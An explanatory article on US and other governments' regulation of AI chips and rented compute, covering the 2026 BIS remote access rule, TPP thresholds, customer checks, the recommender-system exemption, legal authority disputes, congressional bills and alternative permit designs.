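# Regulating access to AI chips: permits for sale and rental, customer checks, and protection of training clusters against theft

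## What are AI chips and rented compute, and why would a government regulate them?

AI chips are the specialised processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and governments regulate who may buy or rent them. The United States has gone furthest. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. The BIS rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (the remote access rule) came into force on 19 November 2026. It was the first to require a licence because of chips that a customer uses over a network and never possesses. Governments also use identity checks on customers, security standards for data centres, and public programmes that give researchers computing time.

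### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and a chip with thousands of small cores does this far faster than the general-purpose processor in an office computer. Many AI chips descend from graphics processors, so people in the industry still call them GPUs. The usual example is the H100 from the American company Nvidia, which draws up to 700 watts.

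A server is a single computer, and an AI server commonly holds eight such chips together with ordinary processors, storage and network connections. Servers are mounted in steel cabinets called racks. In the newest designs, the whole rack works as one computer, as in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips. A training cluster links many servers or racks with fast networking so that they can train one model together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud business. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, it would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

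Once a model has been trained, the same kind of chip runs it, and engineers call this inference. A training run takes vastly more computing power, or compute, than a single answer from the finished model. But answers to millions of users add up, and most AI compute goes to inference.

### How to measure compute

Regulators measure computing work and hardware strength in different units. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any run above 10²⁶ operations.

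US export law measures hardware by total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review (2026) defines TPP as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers. The rate is doubled because each step contains a multiplication and an addition, so in practice TPP is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length.

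The H100 shows how this works, and where a careless reader goes wrong. The datasheet from NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. The asterisk, as an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains, means that the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Without it the speed is half:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations a second

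1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the score is the same. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their scores. A GB200 rack, with 72 chips at 36,000 each, has an aggregate TPP of 2,592,000. Amazon's 20,000 H100s would total about 317 million, some 26 times the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million.

TPP measures only peak speed, so an idle H100 scores as high as a busy one. Calculating how much work the hardware does also requires knowing how long it runs. At 16-bit precision, the 20,000-chip cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days if every chip ran at its peak throughout, which never happens in real training runs.

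### From designer to renting customer

A chip passes through many companies before anyone trains a model on it. A designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Other firms package and test the chips. Server makers build them into machines, which they sell directly or through resellers to data centre owners. The owners may use the machines themselves or act as compute providers and rent them to others.

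A few companies dominate the early stages of the AI chip supply chain. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs above 90 per cent. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC held about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for more advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung made the rest. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. These shares date from 2020 to 2023 and may have changed since. The later stages involve more companies. Resellers are numerous and easy to set up, and although Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing outside China, smaller providers also rent out AI chips.

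A regulator can reach nearly every advanced chip through a few designers and foundries, so some rules apply at that stage of the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is aimed at foundries and at the firms that assemble and test chips. But a foundry does not know who will rent a chip three years later. National Law Review lists three ways in which a Chinese company barred from buying advanced chips could still get their computing power before November 2026: it could rent time in a data centre abroad, have chips diverted through a third country, or design its own and have a foreign foundry make them. Each route branches off the supply chain at a different stage, and the remote access rule has a separate provision for each.

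### What a customer rents, and what the provider sees

Large clusters cost so much to build that most AI developers rent computing power instead. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what cloud providers can learn about these customers, drawing on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six of the companies. What a provider can learn depends on how much control of the machine it gives the customer.

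| Form of rental | What the customer gets | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | A share of a server, or all of it, through software that imitates a separate computer | Account details, chips and hours, power draw, network traffic, how hard the chips are working |
| Whole server ("bare metal") | The machine itself, with responsibility for all its software | Account details, chips and hours, power draw and network traffic; activity inside the chips only with difficulty |
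| Dedicated cluster | Many servers on a fast network, closed to other customers | The same as for the servers it consists of, plus the pattern of traffic between them |
| Access to a finished model | Answers from a model that another company runs | The company running the model receives every prompt; a data centre that rents chips to that company sees only the company |

In the first three forms, the provider does not normally see the customer's code or data, and the industry has deliberately designed its services that way. Heim and colleagues exclude access to finished models from their definition of a compute provider because the customer has no hardware to direct.

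A provider can still infer a good deal about what a customer is running. Large-scale training in 2024 kept tens of thousands of chips in steady use, with regular traffic among them and little traffic with the outside world. Researchers who trained software to recognise AI workloads from such signals reached 95 per cent accuracy on one public dataset. That figure overstates the method's reliability, because the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a handful of hardware set-ups. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer can also disguise a training run, though this makes it somewhat less efficient.

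A customer can hardly disguise how many chips it rented and for how long, because the provider bills for them. Multiplying chips by hours gives a ceiling on the work done, whatever the work was. Someone who rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days cannot have performed more than about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 16-bit precision. That rules out a run of 10²⁶ operations, unless the customer was also renting from other providers.

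### The case for compute as a lever

A government could regulate AI through its training data, algorithms, researchers, finished models or chips. Sastry and colleagues (nineteen authors, several then at OpenAI) argue that chips are the most practical of these to govern. Their argument starts from the importance of computing power, or compute, to AI. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years, while the amount a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. Developing the most advanced models therefore requires a very large cluster of chips, which few organisations have.

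They add four properties to this. One is that compute is detectable, because a big training cluster fills an industrial building, draws tens of megawatts and needs permits for its power supply. They concede that an owner could hide a cluster underground or inside a factory, and that most large data centres hold ordinary computers, so an inspector who finds the building still does not know what runs inside.

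Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Only one customer can use it at a time. Algorithms are harder to restrict, since anyone can copy a published paper for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. But the power to exclude belongs to whoever has the chip, which complicates any regulation of rental. Once a chip is in a Malaysian data centre, the US government can cut off a user only through the Malaysian operator, and the remote access rule is roughly an attempt to do that.

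The third and plainest property is that compute is quantifiable. One can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for research talent. The fourth is the narrow supply chain. In the paper's scorecard, compute is rated "high" on all four properties, while data, algorithms and talent are not rated "high" on any. These ratings are judgements by people arguing for compute governance rather than measurements, but the contrast between a physical chip and a file is hard to dispute.

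Waiting to regulate the finished product, as with most goods, is risky because a finished model is a file. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be stolen or posted online, and a copy then runs on few enough chips to escape notice. For the same reason, compute controls mainly affect large training runs and large deployments and barely affect small-scale use. The authors themselves expect better algorithms and hardware to make the controls less effective over time.

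### Four aims and the tools that serve them

People who favour regulating compute often want different things from it, and a tool that works for one purpose may be useless for another.

The oldest aim of regulating AI chips is to deny compute to a rival state by requiring permits. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its chip controls in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent them in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS had advised that export law did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The remote access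 rule departs from that advice, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review describes the rule as extending control from the shipment of chips to the provision of their computing power. Customer checks support the permit system, because a seller who does not know who owns the customer cannot tell whether the sale needs a permit.

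Detecting dangerous training is a separate goal that has little to do with a customer's nationality. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that providers identify customers who use compute above a set threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Banks use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a client is and who owns or controls it. These checks are the main tool for detecting dangerous training, and they have to cover domestic customers too, because export permits do not. National Law Review points out that the remote access rule, as written, does not cover compute rented from a data centre inside the United States, where an American developer could train a hazardous model without needing an export licence.

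Customer checks don't stop intruders who were never customers, so preventing theft also calls for security requirements. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without owning a training cluster, which can defeat the purpose of the permit. Providers already guard their buildings and networks. Heim and colleagues judge that this is enough against most opportunistic attackers if the customer is also careful, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

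Governments may also regulate chips to share out a scarce supply. Sastry and colleagues report that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders, and that academic researchers have fallen far behind industry. A government can reserve supply through public computing centres, such as those of the European Union's EuroHPC programme, or through credits with private providers. It can also exempt small buyers from permits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allowed one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and has since rescinded.

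One legal text can pursue several aims. The conditions that BIS set in January 2026 for licensing certain chips to China, printed in the Federal Register, cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. They also forbid diverting foundry capacity from American orders, to protect supply, and require the recipient to screen remote users, to support denial. These aims can also conflict. Heim and colleagues warn that every new duty on providers and customers raises the cost of entry and could strengthen the largest cloud companies, so a check that helps a government notice dangerous training may leave small buyers with fewer places to rent.

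## When does US law require a licence to sell or rent out AI chips?

US law requires a licence for some sales of AI chips, depending on how powerful the chips are, which country they are going to and who ultimately owns the buyer. Since 19 November 2026, the requirement has also depended on who will use the chips over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these conditions over four years, and the remote access rule is hard to follow without the earlier ones.

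### Chips, countries and parent companies

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022 and revised the performance limits a year later. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists the new limits. A chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a in the US control list, if it scores 4,800 TPP or more. The H100 scores 15,832, more than three times that limit. A chip with as little as 1,600 TPP also falls into this category if its performance density, the TPP per square millimetre of chip, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. Some chips that have at least 1,600 TPP but don't meet either test for 3A090.a belong to a second category, 3A090.b.

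Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan. US law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS has kept that rule's worldwide scope for AI chips.

In the 2023 revision, BIS also began requiring a licence to sell controlled chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, listed as Country Group D:5, are China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. A restricted-country company can therefore be a firm in Shanghai or its subsidiary in Frankfurt.

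BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have gone much further. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. It set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with terms that varied by tier of country, and a new control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took another eighteen months.

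Throughout that time, the regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS enforced only in part. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* explains that this gave exporters reason to doubt whether BIS was enforcing the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that the 2023 requirement still applied, in every country except the United States, to any company with a headquarters or parent in a restricted country. BIS also granted what Mondaq describes as a limited temporary reprieve to genuine operators of data centres that were already using the chips.

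Direct sales to China had meanwhile become easier. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS put the policy into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The sales still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), case-by-case review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit at 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds it at 36,000.

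### What the remote access rule added

BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when it was published three days later. The bureau's announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls AI chips "advanced SI semiconductors" and AI models "SI models", where SI stands for Super Intelligence. According to a footnote, this is because Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, uses that term in place of artificial intelligence. Only the vocabulary has changed. An H100 is an SI semiconductor, and a model doesn't have to reach any particular level of ability for the rule to apply.

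The central provision, § 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, makes a licence necessary when four things are true together:

- someone exports covered goods, ships them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within one;
- the goods are going to a data centre outside the United States;
- that data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies;
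- the sender has "knowledge" of this at the time.

The covered goods include the chips in both categories of 3A090, the computers that contain them, related software and technology, and products listed elsewhere in the control list that contain such chips. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own is outside this provision. Export law often lets a foreign manufacturer ignore American parts if they are a small enough share of the product's value, but BIS has ruled that out here, so a Malaysian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips can't avoid the controls on the grounds that most of the servers' value is Malaysian.

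"Knowledge" is broader in export law than in ordinary speech, because it includes awareness that something is highly probable. Failing to ask does not protect a seller. If a data centre will not or cannot supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge until the seller resolves the doubt.

The words "to or for" widen the test further. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that they cover a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. The rule therefore covers a Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a client in Beijing, even if the client never logs in to a machine. On the widest reading, it also covers a European developer that rents chips in Thailand and supplies its finished model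 to a Chinese bank. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives much the same reading, that the rule covers access used to train or supply models that go to restricted-country companies.

It is less clear how much Chinese ownership makes a company restricted. BIS defines restricted companies by where their headquarters or ultimate parent is located, but it also expects data centres to check for "direct or indirect ownership or control". Holland & Knight thinks BIS is reading "ultimate parent" broadly, to include control as well as ownership.

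BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of the standing exceptions in export law applies. BIS can also notify an individual company that a specific shipment needs a licence. This lets it act on intelligence about a particular data centre without having to show what the seller knew.

### How much hardware is 12 million TPP?

National Law Review converted BIS's threshold into a number of chips, which BIS had not done. For the H100, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips exceed the threshold.

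| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Smallest number over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

These installations are small by industry standards. The 758 H100s would fill 95 eight-chip servers, which together draw a little under one megawatt before cooling. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre filled with H100 servers would hold about 7,800 chips, roughly ten times the new threshold. But the 10-megawatt figure covers the whole building, while the new threshold counts only what restricted-country companies can use.

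The threshold is also low compared with the largest training runs. At 16-bit precision, 758 H100s running at their theoretical peak would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a small order. BIS aims to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips.

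The length of a rental makes no difference. A Chinese company with access to 800 H100s for a single day exceeds the threshold, at 12.7 million TPP, while one with access to 700 for a whole year stays below it, at 11.1 million.

An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the chips among several networked buildings. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are separate sites connected, even if only digitally, to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Four sites with 200 H100s each, or 3.2 million TPP per site, would be below the threshold separately but above it together if the operator runs them as a pool.

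### Each customer, or all of them together?

Suppose an operator in Johor rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has access to 3.2 million TPP, and the five together have access to 15.8 million. The operator's supplier needs a licence only if BIS adds the five companies' totals together.

BIS's own explanation can support either answer. It refers to a significant volume of computing power provided "to or for an entity", in the singular, and a few lines later to significant volumes provided to "companies". Lawyers' summaries differ in the same way. One National Law Review article describes access for "a company", and another describes access for "companies". WilmerHale says the calculation counts the access that "companies within the IFR's scope receive" at a site or across linked sites (IFR means interim final rule).

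Counting the customers together is the better reading, though not a certain one. BIS describes its target as data centres that supply significant volumes of compute to such companies. If it counted each customer separately, a data centre could serve fifty Chinese companies with 700 H100s each and never need a licence, which would largely defeat that aim. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted-country customers from the rest, which treats those customers as one group. The firm also says companies should send BIS comments on the threshold and the counting method in particular, by 19 January 2027. Until BIS clarifies, an operator who adds all such customers together is safe under either reading.

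### Chips that are already installed

Most export controls apply when goods move, but a data centre can change customers without moving its chips, so BIS also requires a licence for some changes in how chips are used after export. If a foreign data centre starts providing more than the threshold to restricted-country companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. Anyone who ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement.

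Under the BIS rule, a data centre that was already providing significant compute to such companies before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, or by 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means that its next order of chips would be refused. A separate clause gave some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

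### The exemption for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use AI chips to decide which products or videos to show each user, and BIS does not regard this use as the same threat to national security. A data centre needs no licence under § 744.24 if restricted-country companies use the compute it provides them only for "commercial recommender systems". BIS defines these as tools designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

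This exemption matters because large Chinese internet companies run both kinds of system, and the same chip can serve either. A cluster that ranks videos during the day and trains a chatbot at night loses the exemption because its use is no longer exclusive. But a compute provider does not normally see its customer's code or data, so the exporter's report will often rely on what the customer says about itself.

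### Which countries need a licence whatever the use

The remote access rule also contains a simpler requirement, based on destination alone. Sending advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted to buyers who could not get one. This applies even to a shipment to a Malaysian bank with no Chinese customers. BIS has waived the requirement for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that the supplier sends monthly reports.

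The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion. These five countries join a longer list of destinations that already required a licence, including the embargoed countries and those in groups D:1 and D:4.

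AI chips for the United Arab Emirates already required a licence, but law firms disagree about whether the country belongs on the list of new countries. Holland & Knight present the requirement as new, while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and BIS's own summary name only the other five. An earlier rule, printed in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the UAE out of the D:4 group and into a favoured one on 10 July 2026, but expressly kept the licence requirement for AI chips. It exempted UAE government agencies, two AI companies based there, and certain American AI companies with their subsidiaries. The two local companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

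Exporters to the UAE therefore already needed a licence four months before the remote access rule, with the same kind of exception for approved buyers. The UAE's current requirement continues that earlier one, and the UAE is not one of the five added countries. Holland & Knight's description probably reflects how the rule was drafted. The July requirement relied partly on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, so when BIS repealed the worldwide requirement in November, it would have needed to write out the UAE's separately.

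The repeal also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights and its special authorisations for data centres. However, BIS tightened its rules for chips that a foreign foundry makes to a customer's own design. A foundry now has fewer ways to show that a powerful chip is not meant for a data centre, and some of those ways depend on where the designer has its headquarters. Designers in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for those that do not already have a separate status from BIS, "approved".

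### Why data centres inside the United States fall outside

A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Johor can trigger the remote access rule, but one that rents 5,000 in Virginia cannot, even though it gets more computing power. This is because Section 744.24 applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. National Law Review points out that a chip installed in an American data centre has not been exported, and that the regulations define a transfer as a change within a foreign country. BIS's instructions to sellers also refer to the "foreign data center".

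The operator's nationality makes no difference. The rule would cover a data centre that Microsoft ran in Malaysia but not one that a Malaysian company ran in Texas. The government may find this gap tolerable, since American authorities can subpoena or search a data centre in Texas far more easily than one abroad. But BIS would need a power other than export control to close it.

### Does BIS have the authority?

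BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It also claims that many rentals to Chinese companies were already unlawful.

A 2023 provision, § 744.23(a)(3), requires a licence for AI hardware that is "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in a restricted country. Most companies took "entity" to mean the buyer or recipient of the hardware. According to the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the phrase has always also covered a company that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's total compute. BIS advises anyone who broke the requirement under this reading to report themselves.

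The two tests cover different data centres. If a site with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese company, it provides only 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new threshold, but the 2023 provision would apply because the customer has more than half the capacity. If a site with 20,000 H100s rents 2,000 to a Chinese company, the 2023 provision would not apply because the customer has only a tenth of the capacity, but the new one would because the customer has 31.7 million TPP.

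Lawyers have objected to BIS's statements about earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". National Law Review treats them as a retroactive prohibition, because the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing sold as a service. They are also hard to reconcile with BIS's older advice that providing computing capacity was not an export. In 2025, the bureau said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited cloud services to China.

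BIS could reply that its older advice concerned the cloud provider's service, whereas the 2023 provision concerns the shipment of a chip. An exporter who sends 10,000 chips to Malaysia, knowing that one Chinese company will use nearly all of them, has arguably exported them for that company, whatever the legal status of the later service. This reading of the provision is plausible, but it is harder to explain why BIS waited three years to announce it while the rentals went on openly.

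The argument about past rentals affects who may owe penalties. BIS's power over future rentals depends on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. The remote access rule is therefore more legally secure for new chips than for chips an operator already has. Shipping new chips to a data centre is an export, and BIS has long attached conditions to exports according to their end use. When an operator rents its existing chips to a new Chinese customer, no chips move. But BIS's regulations already define a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, which gives the bureau some legal basis for regulating such rentals.

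The 90-day deadline is the weakest part of the rule. An operator that continues to serve a Chinese customer it has had since 2025 makes no new shipment and no change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specify which prohibition a licence to continue would lift. The firm also doubts whether the statute supports every aspect of the rule, insofar as BIS is licensing a service that foreign companies provide.

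Part of their evidence is that BIS had asked Congress for the power. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 statute to cover remote access explicitly, letting the Commerce Department require licences for it when the use of the equipment could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS's support for it suggests that the agency's own officials saw a gap in the law, though an agency may also want a clearer statute just to avoid litigation. If the bill became law, it would remove most of the doubt about future rentals, but the dispute over the 2023 provision would remain.

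### What Congress may add

Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Supporters of chip controls have therefore tried to attach their bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would affect licences most directly. Its House sponsor is Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) describes it as modelled on Congress's review of large foreign arms sales. The version introduced in the House would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint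 resolution.

That power would be difficult to use. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, and the president's own administration would have proposed the licence. The main effect might be publicity, since the department would have to tell Congress about large sales before they happened.

The White House at first appeared hostile to the bill. In January 2026 David Sacks, then its adviser on AI, endorsed a post objecting that the bill would limit the president's authority over chip exports. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise selling H200s to China, but that he himself advised against it. By November the administration was negotiating over the text. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had added provisions aimed at Chinese access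 to American chips through overseas data centres, although it had not endorsed the bill. Depending on their wording, those provisions could give the remote access rule some of the statutory support it now lacks.

Congress is considering it alongside the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, and the Match Act, which would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. By early November, the Senate's version of the defence bill contained all three measures, while the version the House had passed contained nothing comparable. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said he would work to keep the measures in the final text.

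On 4 December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last obstacle in Congress's negotiations over the three bills had gone. According to people familiar with the talks, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include them in the annual defence bill after the leaders of both chambers had agreed, and the texts had changed little. The three bills had also survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes. The year before, the White House had backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill.

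## How else could a permit for AI compute be designed?

A government that uses permits to control AI compute has to decide who must apply, when a permit is required, and how closely officials examine each application. Under the remote access rule, sellers and foreign data centres apply to BIS, which judges each case. Whether they need a permit depends on the users' nationality and computing power. Malaysia and China have made different choices, and the US government has negotiated other terms for buyers in the Gulf. Some researchers want permits for every large user of AI chips, including those in the United States.

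### Who should have to apply?

Sellers are the easiest to regulate. There are few large ones, they already employ export lawyers, and customs officers can hold a shipment before it leaves. But a seller knows little about what happens after delivery.

Data centre operators know more about later customers, so they are better placed to hold a permit for rented compute. But many operators only provide the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own servers, an arrangement called colocation. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) quotes an analyst, Royce Tan, who warns that these operators may not be able to tell who ultimately uses the machines.

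Another design has the customer apply for the permit, as Chinese companies do when they want to buy Nvidia chips. Officials then see a company's whole demand, even if it buys from several sellers. But a customer with something to hide can apply through a front company, and a government has little power over customers abroad.

A permit can also attach to the training run, so that a developer needs permission to train a particular model, whoever owns the chips. Companies that only run finished models need no permit. Suppose a developer rents 300 H100s from each of four providers and trains one model across all of them, which slows training somewhat. No provider sees a large customer, but the run still needs a permit. A dishonest developer can avoid applying, however, so someone with access to the chips has to check.

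### What should trigger the permit?

The simplest trigger for a permit is the number of chips a company owns, because officials can compare it with sales records. However, this misses everyone who rents. Counting all the chips a customer can use includes renters, but it treats a company that trains language models the same as one that forecasts the weather.

A permit trigger set in FLOP measures the work done, so it covers a slow run on a small cluster that a trigger based on chip count would not cover. But officials cannot verify the FLOP total beforehand, so they have to rely on the developer's estimate or check the hardware while it runs.

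Basing a permit requirement on nationality is convenient if the aim is to deny compute to a rival state. But it doesn't prevent dangerous training by a country's own companies, and it favours some businesses over others for reasons unrelated to how they use the chips. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* expect Malaysia's data centre business to shift towards American companies because those companies are exempt from the new shipment licence.

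### Notification, standing authorisation or licence

With a notification, a company tells the government what it is doing and carries on. With a standing authorisation, officials approve a buyer or a group of buyers once, usually with conditions, and later shipments go through without review. With a case-by-case licence, officials decide on every application, which gives them the most control and takes companies the most time.

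The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule used all of these, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Exporters could send China certain chips, mostly weaker ones or ones not meant for data centres, if they notified BIS at least 25 days ahead. They had to say whether the chips were going into a cluster, how powerful it would be, and whether outsiders would use it through a cloud service. Companies based in close allied countries had a standing exception. They signed one certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on without permission. The exporter had to file it with BIS only if the recipient's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Small orders fell under the yearly allowance described earlier, and most other large orders needed a licence or a special status for the data centre.

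The law firm Morgan Lewis compares the rule to wartime rationing in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). It also notes that many of the rule's conditions survived in approvals that the Trump administration negotiated one at a time.

The table compares the remote access rule with the other systems discussed here. The last system is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

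| System | Who applies or reports | Trigger | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote access rule, 2026 | Seller or foreign data centre | More than 12 million TPP available to restricted-country companies | Case-by-case licence |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 to January 2025 | Developer, or owner of a cluster | Training run above 10²⁶ operations, or cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second | Notification |
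| Malaysian trade permit, since July 2025 | Whoever ships the chips | US AI chips leaving or passing through Malaysia | Permit for the shipment |
| Malaysian disclosure plan, November 2026 | Data centre | Having chips that are under US export controls | Notification |
| US terms for the UAE, since July 2026 | Nobody, for approved buyers | Identity of the buyer | Standing authorisation |
| Chinese purchase limits, 2026 | Chinese buyer | Buying Nvidia's H200 | Case-by-case approval |
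| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Governments for clusters and training runs | Cluster above 16 H100s, or run above 10²² operations | Register and monitoring for clusters; approval or ban for runs |

### The American reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 is the closest the United States has come to regulating compute used by its own companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power.

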